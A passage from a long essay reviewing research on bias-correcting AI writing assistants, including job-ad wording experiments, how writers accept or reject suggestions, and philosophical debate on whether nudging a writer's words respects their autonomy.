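| Family responsibilities | parental leave against long hours | +0.31 |
| Diversity policy | "Equal Opportunity Employer" | +0.10 (not significant at the 5% level) |
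| Inclusive culture | "supportive", "empowering" | +0.07 |

If these estimates are right, making an ad's personality words more feminine would reduce the number of women in the job. But ads for occupations with many women already tend to use more feminine personality words, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two by using the length of each ad as an "instrument". This method assumes that length is related to who does the job only through the kind of wording being studied. That assumption is doubtful, because an ad for a hospital manager is probably longer than one for a warehouse worker for many reasons that may also affect how many women do each job.

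The study is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if an employer reworded an ad. Its result on family responsibilities is still the most believable of the six, because "parental leave" and "long hours" describe conditions that affect whether someone can take the job. A writing assistant can remind an employer to mention parental leave, but it doesn't change whether the employer offers it.

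Neither kind of diversity language had a detectable effect on the share of workers from racial minorities. *Language in job advertisements* suggests that minority job seekers may see such claims as insincere, or that employers may screen out minority applicants at a later stage.

### Why the results differ

The effect of wording on readers may depend partly on how clearly it indicates whom the employer wants. In *Gender-Targeted Job Ads in the Recruitment Process*, Kuhn, Shen and Zhang found that explicit requests for men on a Chinese job board reduced women's share of applicants by 15 percentage points. Age stereotypes are less explicit, but in *Age Discrimination and Age Stereotypes in Job Ads*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) found that they also made older workers less likely to apply, with an effect comparable to that of employers' direct discrimination in hiring. A word like "determined"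 is a much vaguer hint, since plenty of women would describe themselves that way.

Grammatical gender probably matters for the same reason. A woman who reads "ingeniero" sees a masculine noun where the employer could have used a form that includes her. English has few gendered job titles left, so the Spanish and German results may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing "competitive" in an English ad. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, because gender-neutral wording in Spanish had no effect on average.

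The studies also changed the wording in different ways. Gaucher and colleagues compared masculine wording with feminine wording, while He and Kang replaced masculine words with neutral ones such as "motivation to achieve results". Kang and He argue that feminising an ad can provoke a backlash and disadvantage women who don't present themselves as feminine. If some women dislike feminised ads, a score running from masculine to feminine, like the one Castilla and Rho used, could hide a benefit from neutral wording. However, their experiment included a neutral version, which attracted no more women than the others.

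Differences in what the researchers counted may matter more. In the German experiment, business and management ads got about 40% more clicks from women under the new titles, so part of the effect came before anyone opened the ad. Castilla and Rho's experiment assigned the wording only after people had clicked the link, and their platform data covered people who had viewed the posting. Both would miss women who saw a title in a list and kept scrolling. This does not explain the disagreement with He and Kang, who edited the body of the ad.

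Del Carpio and Fujiwara's explanation is that neutral wording is a signal, something an applicant can see that indicates something she can't. Suppose 30% of firms welcome women, and that 60% of those firms write neutral ads, compared with 10% of the others. An applicant who sees a neutral ad can work out the chance that the firm is welcoming:

P(welcoming | neutral ad) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

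Suppose a writing assistant neutralises half of the ads that aren't already neutral, at both kinds of firm. Neutral ads then come from 80% of welcoming firms and 55% of the others, and the chance that a firm with a neutral ad is welcoming falls to about 38%. If the assistant corrects every ad, the chance falls to 30%, which is what the applicant would have guessed without reading the ad. Firms that welcome women can then no longer show it through neutral wording.

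This account fits the spillovers well. It may also help explain the German result, because the edited ads appeared on outside job sites, where they may have been rare among the ads around them. Other explanations, such as that "ingeniera/o" makes it easier to picture a woman in the job, don't clearly predict that the effect would fade as neutral ads became common. Developers could therefore see an assistant succeed in a small trial with a few employers, then lose its benefit once most employers used it.

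### More applicants and more hires

An employer that attracts more women may not hire more of them. In Del Carpio and Fujiwara's experiment, a 3.9-point rise in women's share of applicants would mean one more woman in about every 26 hires, if employers hired women in proportion to their applications. Some employers recorded their decisions on the site, and for the ads that stood out, women's share of the candidates who passed the first screening rose by 4.6 points. Their share of hires seemed to rise too, but fewer than a quarter of the ads had hiring data, and the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

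Employers, rather than the quality of the additional applicants, may be the obstacle. Neither Del Carpio and Fujiwara nor Gorny and colleagues found that neutral wording made applicants noticeably weaker by the job sites' own scores. But on the Chinese job board, women who applied for jobs that asked for men got fewer callbacks than other applicants, so the request was an accurate sign of their chances. Deleting it would bring in more women without making the employer any more willing to interview them.

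In 2011, Gaucher and colleagues pointed out another risk of feminised ads. An employer who advertises for someone warm and sympathetic may start to judge applicants on warmth and reject assertive women as not nice enough.

An experiment with an actual language-model assistant, though not one designed to correct bias, shows how far applications and hires can diverge. An online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an early version of the results, reports that posts from these employers got 5% more applications but were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. A later version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, concludes that the offer drew additional posts from employers who were less intent on hiring. The assisted posts were also more generic and gave job seekers less information,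 which wasted their time.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* reports that job seekers who got algorithmic help with their résumés were hired 8% more often and at 10% higher wages. Researchers could test a bias-correcting assistant the same way, by giving it to a random group of employers and recording whom they hire.

### Better wording for an unchanged workplace

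In the Latin American experiment, the site's staff chose the neutral wording, but applicants had good reason to think the employer had. Employers consented only in that they were notified and could opt out, which two did. The employers were no more likely to write neutral ads themselves afterwards. A woman who applied because "ingeniera/o" suggested flexible hours and female colleagues was relying on wording that had been assigned at random.

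Gorny and colleagues found that a gender-fair job title can be an honest signal of support for gender equality when employers choose it themselves. The people with hiring experience who chose such titles for a test ad did so more because they supported gender equality than because they expected more applicants. When an assistant applies the same title by default, the title is no longer evidence of that support. Until job seekers realise how common the assistant has become, they will keep reading the title as the employer's choice.

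Correcting an ad can also make it more accurate. Many firms probably write "ingeniero" out of habit, so the word misleads a woman who takes it as a sign that she isn't wanted. "Dominant" is also misleading in an ad for a job that mostly involves careful teamwork. In *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, Cheryan and Muragishi (2025) note that an employer may value collaboration and still ask for people who are "independent" and "competitive".

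If a firm ranks its staff every quarter and dismisses the lowest, "competitive" describes it fairly, and removing the word hides something an applicant would want to know. Even a careful edit can soften the facts. In He and Kang's study, the investment firm's staff checked that the ad's content stayed the same, yet "passion for capital markets" became "interest in capital markets", which makes the job sound less demanding.

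Someone misled by an ad may lose an evening on an application, or may leave a good job for a bad one. Cheryan and Muragishi warn that if a firm changes its ads while the rest of its culture remains highly masculine, employees may see the firm as hypocritical and may suffer as a result. More hopefully, they also suggest that new wording may bring in people who don't fit the old culture and who then begin to change it. Nobody has yet tested either possibility by following people into the jobs that reworded ads attracted them to.

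An assistant could reduce the risk by asking about the workplace before it changes the wording. For "competitive", it could ask whether colleagues compete for bonuses or the job is just hard to get. If the ad doesn't mention hours or parental leave, it could ask what the firm offers. The employer might not like how the answers look in print, but applicants could use them to decide whether to apply.

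## Whether writers accept the corrections

Readers see corrected wording only if the writer keeps it. Companies and researchers often report that writers "accept" suggestions, but the word can mean several things. Dana's manager might accept "restored the system" by pressing a key to insert it into her review, or by leaving it there through the final edit instead of changing it back to "helped". Accepting could also mean saying, when asked, that the assistant's version was better, or still approving of it after learning that the developer wanted the assistant to counter stereotypes about women.

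Inserting, keeping, preferring and approving of a correction often go together, so they are easy to confuse. But a writer can insert a phrase to save typing and keep it because a deadline is close, and may prefer it only because it reads better. Writers can approve of the phrase as a correction only if they know what it is meant to correct.

### What a 73% acceptance rate measures

In the hiring experiment, participants inserted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer. That figure covers all three groups, including the people whose assistant offered stereotyped phrases about warmth. Participants may have inserted phrases without endorsing their purpose, so the figure is not evidence that they supported correcting the stereotype.

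Participants also could not endorse the purpose, because Liu and colleagues did not tell them about it while they wrote. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked?* presents this as the point of the method, which worked by "subtly shifting the language" rather than by telling evaluators to be fair. The researchers could easily have explained the purpose at the end, shown participants their inserted phrases, and asked which they wanted to keep. Some would probably have been pleased with the help and others annoyed, but the 73% insertion rate does not show how many of each.

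Writers are less likely to accept a correction that plainly contradicts what they had in mind. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories, some with up to three predicted next words on offer, as on a phone keyboard. For each story, the predictions either all followed stereotypes about gender and sexuality or all went against them, for example by offering "she" for a doctor. Participants overrode the counter-stereotypical predictions much more often than the stereotypical ones. In some scenarios, the counter-stereotypical predictions increased the number of stories that broke with the stereotype, but such stories never outnumbered the stereotypical ones.

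Baumler and Daumé think suggestions alone could achieve no more than this, since a real product would be unlikely to offer only counter-stereotypical words. That seems right for single words, though a longer phrase might do more. The overrides are also hard to interpret as objections. Someone who types "he" after "the president" may be picturing a particular man, and would then have good reason to reject "she" whatever they think about women in politics. The effects were weaker for personality traits, which are less obvious in a text than a pronoun. Writers probably insert a phrase like "confident in financial analysis" so often partly because it doesn't contradict anything they have firmly decided.

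### Preferring text that misrepresents the writer

Writers can prefer an assistant's text even when it changes how they come across in ways they dislike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults about three political proposals each. For each one, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Participants edited this version until it reflected their opinion, and chose which of the two they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

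Writers edited 23% of the AI's paragraphs, usually lightly. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Saving effort can't explain this, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that an AI had written any of them. The researchers had separately asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes in the way they came across. The table compares the ratings with the writers' answers on 100-point scales. A higher tolerance score means writers found the change more acceptable.

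| Effect of AI assistance | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Text seemed more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Text seemed clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Text seemed more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer's opinion seemed more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers generally disliked the idea of an AI changing their apparent politics, emotions or background, but it changed all three. Readers saw writers who used AI as more optimistic and less angry. The odds of readers placing them in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high as without AI, and the odds of taking them for native English speakers were 4.1 times as high. Readers were also slightly more likely to think they were white. These changes were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

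One possible explanation is that writers did not know about the unwelcome changes. To test this, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice, once before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the notice warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, mentioned a welcome effect such as clearer writing, or did both. None of the notices reliably changed how often writers edited or preferred the AI's text.

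Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, which goes a little further than the evidence. Writers who read a general notice may not realize that the paragraph in front of them makes them look extreme, because they may assume the notice applies to other people's paragraphs. Showing them how readers rated their own two versions would be a stronger test.

The other explanation is that writers put up with the unwelcome changes to get the welcome ones, and a third experiment supports it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. It fell by more than half when the model produced several paragraphs and writers were shown the one that a trained program predicted would exaggerate least. But writers preferred the AI's version 49% of the time with this fix, compared with 59% without it. The chosen paragraphs also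 did less to make writers seem clear and confident, an effect the writers had liked.

Writers may gain something from the exaggeration too. In one game, readers could entrust up to 20p to the writer of a paragraph. They gave 2.5p more to writers whose AI version had changed readers' impressions a lot than to writers of unassisted text, but only 0.6p more when the AI version had changed impressions little.

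A bias-correcting rewrite can also improve the writing in other ways. If the assistant turns a rambling paragraph about Dana into a crisp one that also gives her credit for the repair, the manager may choose it because it is crisp. To find out whether managers want the correction, researchers would have to offer them an equally polished version without it. Managers might also be more careful than these participants, who gave opinions in an online study and had no employee to answer to.

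### Control, ownership and sounding like oneself

People can use more of an assistant's text while feeling that less of the result is theirs. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2023) studied 738 American adults who wrote an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. GPT-4 offered some of them self-assured suggestions and others hesitant ones, while a control group wrote without an assistant. People often associate assertive language at work with men, so the self-assured suggestions came close to describing the women who received them in a counter-stereotypical way.

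Participants relied more on the self-assured assistant. On a scale from 0 (the person wrote everything) to 1 (the assistant did), they averaged 0.55, against 0.45 with the hesitant one. But about 49% of those with the self-assured assistant felt a lot of control over the writing process, compared with 61% of those with the hesitant one. They were also less likely to feel that the message was theirs or sounded like them. Judging the two assistants by how much text people inserted would therefore favor the one that left writers feeling less like the author, though that feeling may partly come from having more of the assistant's words in the message.

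Kadoma and colleagues found no gender difference in how included people felt by assertive suggestions, though they had thought that women and people of other minority genders might feel less included. Between 63% and 69% of people in every group agreed that the assistant "was made for people like me", and the gaps in control and ownership were similar for men and for everyone else.

A later, exploratory analysis did find that feeling included was more strongly associated with feeling control and ownership among women and other minority genders than among men. Feeling included also seemed to reduce the loss of control among people who relied heavily on the assistant. But the researchers asked about all these feelings in the same questionnaire after the task, so someone who liked the tool may have answered favourably throughout.

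Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans, who often felt that writing tools were made for someone else. Each participant spent three minutes typing gossip as if texting a best friend. They then discussed how Google Docs had marked the text, and how ChatGPT continued the story when the interviewer asked it to keep their tone. One participant expected a correction tool to change "fleek", slang for perfect, to "flake", and said "it wasn't built for us". Another said autocorrect changed her slang until her messages made no sense.

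They disagreed about ChatGPT's attempt to copy their style. One woman gave it an "A for effort", while another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the way Black characters talked in films from the 1970s. She still wanted software to understand African American English and perhaps reply in it, but without the stereotypes. Two men suggested that writing tools should support African American English to include more people.

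The researchers recruited only people who had used such tools before. Many of these participants resented the tools but kept using them for work because they wanted to sound professional. People who had given the tools up altogether were not in the study and might have been harsher. The interviews also suggest that someone using a bias-correcting assistant may welcome standard English in a job application and hate it in a message to a friend, so one overall rating of the tool would not capture both reactions.

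### Google's inclusive-language warnings

On March 31, Google (2022) announced several new kinds of suggestion for Docs, including more active verbs, shorter phrases and "more inclusive words or phrases". A purple line marked the wording, and writers could click on it to read a short explanation and accept or reject the change. The suggestions were on by default for eligible business and education customers, so writers got corrections they had not asked for. Individual users could turn them off, but at launch only some education customers could do so for a whole organisation. The rest were to get that option in the following weeks.

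Google had promoted the feature with an easy case, replacing "chairman" with "chairperson", in a preview described in ABC15's *Google Docs change includes writing assist feature to make writing more inclusive*. Journalists soon found harder cases. Vice's *Google's AI-Powered 'Inclusive Warnings' Feature Is Very Broken* (2022) reports that Docs warned an employee that "Motherboard", the name of Vice's technology site, might not be inclusive to all readers. Docs also suggested the wording "for all humankind" for John F. Kennedy's inaugural address, but it flagged nothing in an interview in which David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, used racial slurs and talked about hunting Black people.

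Some critics of the feature supported inclusive language. Vice called inclusive writing a good goal and "police officers" more accurate than "policemen", but thought an algorithm was the wrong way to achieve that goal. Conservatives objected to the goal as well as the method. The Washington Times (2022) quoted a fellow of the Heartland Institute, a right-leaning think tank, who called the feature a step towards "even greater Big Tech censorship". It also quoted Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education, who had no problem with suggestions as long as institutions did not make them compulsory, and a business consultant who praised Google for trying.

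Google told Vice that its language models could reflect human biases and that it might never have a complete solution. On April 25 it told The Washington Times that it had paused the inclusive-language suggestions for review, because of concerns that they could "over or undercorrect certain phrases". On May 20 it added to its original announcement that it had paused the rollout of the whole set of features, though people already in an early test would keep them.

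The inclusive suggestions do not seem to have come back in the same form. Google (2023) launched Proofread, a paid successor, in August 2023 and listed suggestions for conciseness, active voice, wording and splitting long sentences, but did not mention inclusive language. An undated Google help page explains how to turn off spelling and grammar suggestions in Docs, but has no entry for inclusive ones. Google may have included some inclusive suggestions under "wording", but it did not advertise this.

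The episode is good evidence that false alarms can make a feature fail, but weaker evidence of what users wanted. Journalists looked for absurd results, while people who accepted a change from "policemen" to "police officers" had no reason to contact a newspaper. Google didn't say in its announcement or its replies to the press how many suggestions people accepted or how many people turned them off.

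### Prompts to reconsider a hostile message

Some of the best evidence on how people treat uninvited corrections to their writing comes from social media, where platforms ask users to reconsider before posting something hostile. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on Twitter with 219,052 people who had written at least one reply that a program classed as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt before such a reply went out, at most twice a day, with buttons to send, edit or delete the reply, and the other half saw no prompt.

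People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37% were less offensive, 60% were just as offensive and 3% were more offensive. Many people had changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks in a swear word. About one prompt in six led to a milder reply or to none, but a company that counted every edit as acceptance would have reported nearly one in three.

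People who got the prompts still sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. They sent about the same number of replies in total, so the prompts did not seem to silence them. They also drafted fewer offensive replies later on, and 13% fewer of them drafted a fifth one during the experiment. But the prompts became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, while the share sent unchanged rose. Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter at the time, suggest varying the wording and design to keep people's attention. A bias checker that puts the same purple line under every "lovely" could become less effective in the same way.

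People may be more receptive if the software suggests alternative wording as well as warning them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In half of the conversations, GPT-3 regularly intercepted one person's message and offered three rephrasings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

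Argyle and colleagues report that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 rephrasings, or about two-thirds, but their analysis of tone covers "all 899" messages that participants replaced with a rephrasing, which is exactly half of 1,798. They do not explain the difference in the main text. If 899 is the right number of acceptances and 2,742 the right number of offers, the acceptance rate was about one-third.

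The effects on the conversation do not depend on that count. When at least one message had triggered a suggestion, the partners of people with the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points better than people in ordinary chats did. The assistant's users did not find their conversations better, but they became more willing to respect opponents' views. Neither the users nor their partners changed their minds about guns more than the control group did. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later. Much of the benefit went to the person reading the message, so a writer who judged the assistant by their own experience might have seen little reason to keep it.

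Telling people that they are getting help from an AI does not always make the help less effective. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that introduced missing viewpoints into discussions about AI in healthcare, and found that it worked even when participants knew it was an AI. This is somewhat encouraging for designs that disclose the AI, but the bot only added arguments, which is easier to tolerate than attempts to change what someone has written.

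Hostility also differs from implicit bias in ways that affect whether people accept a correction. Someone who types an insult usually knows it is one, and a pause gives them time to calm down. Dana's manager is not angry, and could look at "lovely" for a minute without seeing anything wrong. People also agree more about insults. Before the Twitter experiment, labellers checked a sample of replies that the program had selected, and for 95% of them, most of the labellers who saw the reply judged it toxic. Disabled readers agreed far less about subtle ableism. People can also recognize a hostile reply by itself, but the bias in "lovely" may show only when someone compares Dana's review with those of her male colleagues.

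These differences could make writers more or less likely to accept the corrections. A manager who doesn't want to be unfair to Dana may be grateful for the flag, whereas many people who write insults mean them. But the manager may also reject the flag as mistaken, which is harder to do when the flag is on a swear word.

### Differences between writers, and the missing long-term study

There is little evidence that women accept corrections of gender bias more readily than men. Kadoma and colleagues found no gender difference in how much people relied on either assistant. Baumler and Daumé cite studies of software that recommends careers or university subjects, in which participants preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones. In one of those studies, the preference was stronger among women. They also cite a study in which people whose unaided decisions were more gender-biased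 relied more on an AI that shared the bias. If that holds for writing, people whose writing is more biased would be less likely to accept corrections.

Politics clearly affected what commentators said about Google's feature, but commentators are not a sample of users. Argyle and colleagues' participants came from both sides of the gun debate, and the reported acceptance figure combines the two sides. It would be useful to know whether conservatives reject the suggestion "police officer" more often than liberals do when they are writing alone and nobody has told them it is political.

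Whether writers accept a correction probably also depends on the language they write in. "Firefighter" is an ordinary English word that few readers will notice, but the German "Lehrer*innen" has a star in the middle of the noun, and many readers will take it as a political statement. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom use gender-fair language spontaneously, even in countries with advanced policies on it. Similarly, most employers in the Latin American job-ad experiment tolerated neutral wording but did not make a habit of using it.

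None of these studies measured whether people keep using an assistant when they know it corrects implicit bias and can switch it off. The Twitter experiment lasted six weeks, and its users had not chosen to receive the prompts. Argyle and colleagues followed up with their participants after three months, but by then the participants no longer had the assistant. The hiring and story experiments measured what people did with suggestions during a study.

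Word's inclusiveness check would be a good one to study because it is off by default, so most people who have it on presumably chose it. With users' permission, Microsoft could count how many still had it on after a year and how many of its suggestions remained in their finished documents. It would also have to ask the users who kept it on why they did.

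## When it is permissible to steer a writer's words

In the hiring experiment, Liu and colleagues steered participants' descriptions of Jennifer without first asking whether they shared the aim. Philosophers have long debated this kind of influence, mostly using school lunches and pensions as examples, and many of their arguments apply to writing assistants.

### Whether suggestions are nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define it as "any aspect of the choice architecture" (the way options are presented) that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) points out that this definition would include slipping a sedative into a rich uncle's dinner before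 asking him for a loan. He prefers a narrower meaning, in which a nudge changes the circumstances of a choice, as when a cafeteria displays healthy food more prominently.

Counter-stereotypical autocomplete mostly fits the definition of a nudge. A manager can type anything, loses nothing by ignoring a suggestion, and predictably uses more of the suggested words. But Liu and colleagues concede that the analogy is "not perfect". A classic nudge leaves every option in place, whereas their assistant showed writers only one kind of phrase about Jennifer and withheld others the model could have offered. The researchers propose showing neutral and counter-stereotypical suggestions together.

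Showing both would fix that problem, but suggested words also differ from food in other ways. A phrase like "adapts quickly" makes a claim about someone, and the claim may be false. When the researchers gave the model an altered version of the supervisor's letter, they risked misinforming the writer, which moving apples along a counter doesn't do. A manager writing a review also chooses words about somebody else, unlike a diner choosing lunch. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges mainly as a way to make people better off by their own judgment, and that defence doesn't automatically cover steering one person for another's benefit.

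### The case for steering

Liu and colleagues compare their assistant to surroundings that make it easier to keep to a healthy diet. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Many writers, when they think about it, do not want stereotypes to affect how they describe people.
2. They use stereotyped wording anyway, out of habit.
3. An assistant that offers other words at the right moment helps them avoid it.
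4. Helping people act on their own values, while leaving them free to refuse, is compatible with respecting them.

If all four are true, steering these writers is permissible.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, helps explain the conflict between the first two steps. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Hausman gives the similar example of Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday. If Mary identifies with her preference for refusing dessert, someone who moves the mousse out of reach is arguably helping her. A manager who types "lovely" at the end of a long day and regrets it on rereading is in much the same position.

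Hausman doubts that policymakers can rely on this reasoning. They don't know which of Mary's preferences she identifies with, and behavioural economists have found that people often form their preferences when they have to choose. The manager may never have considered whether Dana's tact or her technical work mattered more during the outage. In that case, the phrase "diagnosed the fault" would help to form the manager's opinion rather than bring out an existing one.

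As an alternative, Hausman recommends steering people by rules of thumb that hold for most of them, such as that saving for retirement is wise. A similar rule for performance reviews might be that a review should say what the person did, which is good advice for almost any employee's review. A rule to describe women as analytical is harder to defend because it would be inaccurate for some women and leaves out men.

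A writer can also reject stereotypes without wanting this particular correction. One may want to judge people by their work, and could object that an assistant applies a double standard if it suggests phrases about competence for Jennifer and neutral ones for John. Another may think that employers undervalue kindness, and would resent a tool that replaced words about kindness with words about ambition. The argument works only for writers who would accept the assistant's standard, so writers need a way to find out what that standard is.

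### A writer who disagrees

Suppose Martin, who manages another team, believes that women are generally better with clients than with machines. He has thought about it and is happy to say so. The case for steering his words fails at the first step, because the assistant would be working against his considered opinion.

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes two kinds of nudge. The first helps people do what they want when ignorance, inertia, weakness of will or squeamishness would otherwise stop them. The second pushes people towards something they don't think is in their interest, sometimes because it benefits society. Bovens finds the second kind more worrying. Dana's tired manager is a case of the first kind, and Martin is a case of the second.

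Martin's disagreement isn't decisive, because the women on his team are entitled to a fair review regardless. But this supports an open rule more than a hidden nudge. His employer could require an example for every judgement and send the review back if he left one out.

An open rule restricts Martin more than a suggestion does, yet it may be more respectful. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a similar point in a 2010 essay, quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018). They compare a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message on television. The driver dislikes the law but still decides what to do about it. The message interferes with the viewer's thinking, which Hausman and Welch consider the greater threat. Martin can dispute a rule about examples or complain to his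 own boss, but he can't dispute the purpose of a phrase if he doesn't know it has one.

### Control over one's own judgement

Hausman and Welch distinguish freedom, which depends on the alternatives open to a person, from autonomy, which is a person's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. A default pension contribution leaves employees free to opt out. But if the default works by exploiting inertia rather than by persuading them, their savings partly reflect the tactics of whoever designed the form. *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare* (Gingerich, 2015) quotes a passage in which Hausman and Welch treat attempts to undermine autonomy as a threat to liberty, broadly understood.

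Their objection is stronger for performance reviews than for cafeteria food. A cafeteria nudge changes what someone eats, but may not change their opinion of the food. A review is itself an evaluation, and the employer asks Dana's manager to write it because it wants that manager's judgement, which it doesn't get if the assistant supplies the judgement instead.

Whether this amounts to manipulation depends on how the assistant works. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) suggests that a statement or action can count as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A flag that prompts the manager to describe what Dana did during the outage engages that capacity directly. Autocomplete that supplies a plausible phrase while the manager is looking for a word engages it much less, although the manager can still stop and think.

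Bovens's more practical test is whether a watchful person can spot each instance of the influence. He imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. The government could make this type of influence transparent by announcing that it uses such images, but viewers still couldn't spot any particular one. But in a cafeteria, a watchful diner can see where the fruit is and work out why it was put there. Bovens thinks this is enough, even if nobody puts up a sign, because anyone who objects can notice the influence as it happens.

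Counter-stereotypical autocomplete is only partly visible to the person it steers. A manager writing about Dana can see the suggested words "diagnosed the fault" but can't see that a developer favoured them because Dana is a woman. The manager could retype the sentence with a man's name and compare the suggestions, but a single comparison would prove little because a language model's suggestions can vary from one request to the next. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics* has a more specific test, under which people must be able to infer who is behind a nudge, what it is for and how it works. An ordinary grey phrase ahead of the cursor fails this test because people can't infer its purpose, and often can't infer who chose it.

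Software can also change its approach for each person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for influence that a system keeps adjusting in response to data about its users. A cafeteria has the same counter for everybody, so a critic can inspect it, but a writing assistant can make a new suggestion after every word and learn which phrases a particular manager tends to accept. Only someone with access to the logs could check whether it was steering Martin more strongly than his colleagues.

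### Whether a suggestion gives a reason

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, disputes that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, often in the form of an implicit recommendation. In an experiment he discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a hypothetical patient, which suggests that about 46% would not. When other specialists heard that a colleague had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers treated the difference as an irrational bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs, so it is reasonable to give it some weight.

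If Levy is right, whether a suggestion respects the writer depends on what it is based on. If the assistant has read the incident log and offers "diagnosed the fault" because the log names Dana, the manager has good reason to take the phrase seriously, much as a doctor would a colleague's order. If the phrase comes from a bank of competence words for women, it contains no information about Dana, but it looks the same, so the manager may take it for a recommendation based on Dana's record. Levy accepts that a nudge can undermine autonomy by giving people bad reasons, and a stock phrase that passes for knowledge of the employee does that.

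His earlier paper *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. Asking what Dana did would qualify, since the answer is evidence about her. A critic could still object that if a manager listens to a question from a friendly assistant but would ignore the same question from the personnel department, something other than the question's quality is influencing the manager. That objection seems minor when the manager can check the answer.

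### No assistant is neutral

Some people defend steering as unavoidable. A writing assistant has to suggest some words and leave out others, and even a model without special instructions has leanings, such as the Western ones that Agarwal and colleagues found in GPT-4o. They argue that since the assistant will influence the writer anyway, the developer might as well choose a good influence.

Developers are still responsible for a model's defaults if they leave them alone. If tests show that a model offers "supportive" mainly for women, shipping it unchanged is a decision the developer should have to defend. Writers don't start from a neutral position either, as Baumler and Daumé's story experiment showed when participants overrode many of the suggestions.

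The argument proves less than its defenders need, however, because an assistant can offer no suggestions at all. A manager writing without suggestions is still influenced by their upbringing and the last review they read, but not by the developer. Some suggestions are also more neutral than others, even if none is perfectly neutral. Liu and colleagues themselves used a fairly neutral set of suggestions for John.

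Intention also matters. Hausman and Welch accept that if some kind of influence is truly unavoidable, it must be permissible, and that it matters whether a nudge distorts someone's thinking more than the existing surroundings would. But they maintain that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one person's will on another, even if chance would have shaped it just as strongly. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* similarly argues that governments take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in citizens' lives. A developer who picks "analytical" to change what managers think of women owes those managers an explanation that they aren't owed for the accidents of their upbringing.

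Influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify hiding it. A cafeteria has to put the fruit somewhere, but its managers can explain why they chose that place. Similarly, an assistant could favour competence words and disclose this beside each suggestion.

### Announcing the influence

Studies of defaults suggest that developers face a less stark choice between being open about a nudge and making it work than they would if nudges "work best in the dark", as Bovens suspected.

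Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, asked Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers to complete a practice advance directive, a record of the treatments someone would want when near death and too ill to say. On some forms the answers already ticked favoured comfort, and on others they favoured prolonging life. Participants could change any of them. One group learned about these defaults before filling in the form, and the other learned afterwards and then answered again on a form with nothing ticked. The table shows the average share of answers that favoured comfort across five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

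| | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warning before the form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Explanation afterwards, then a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

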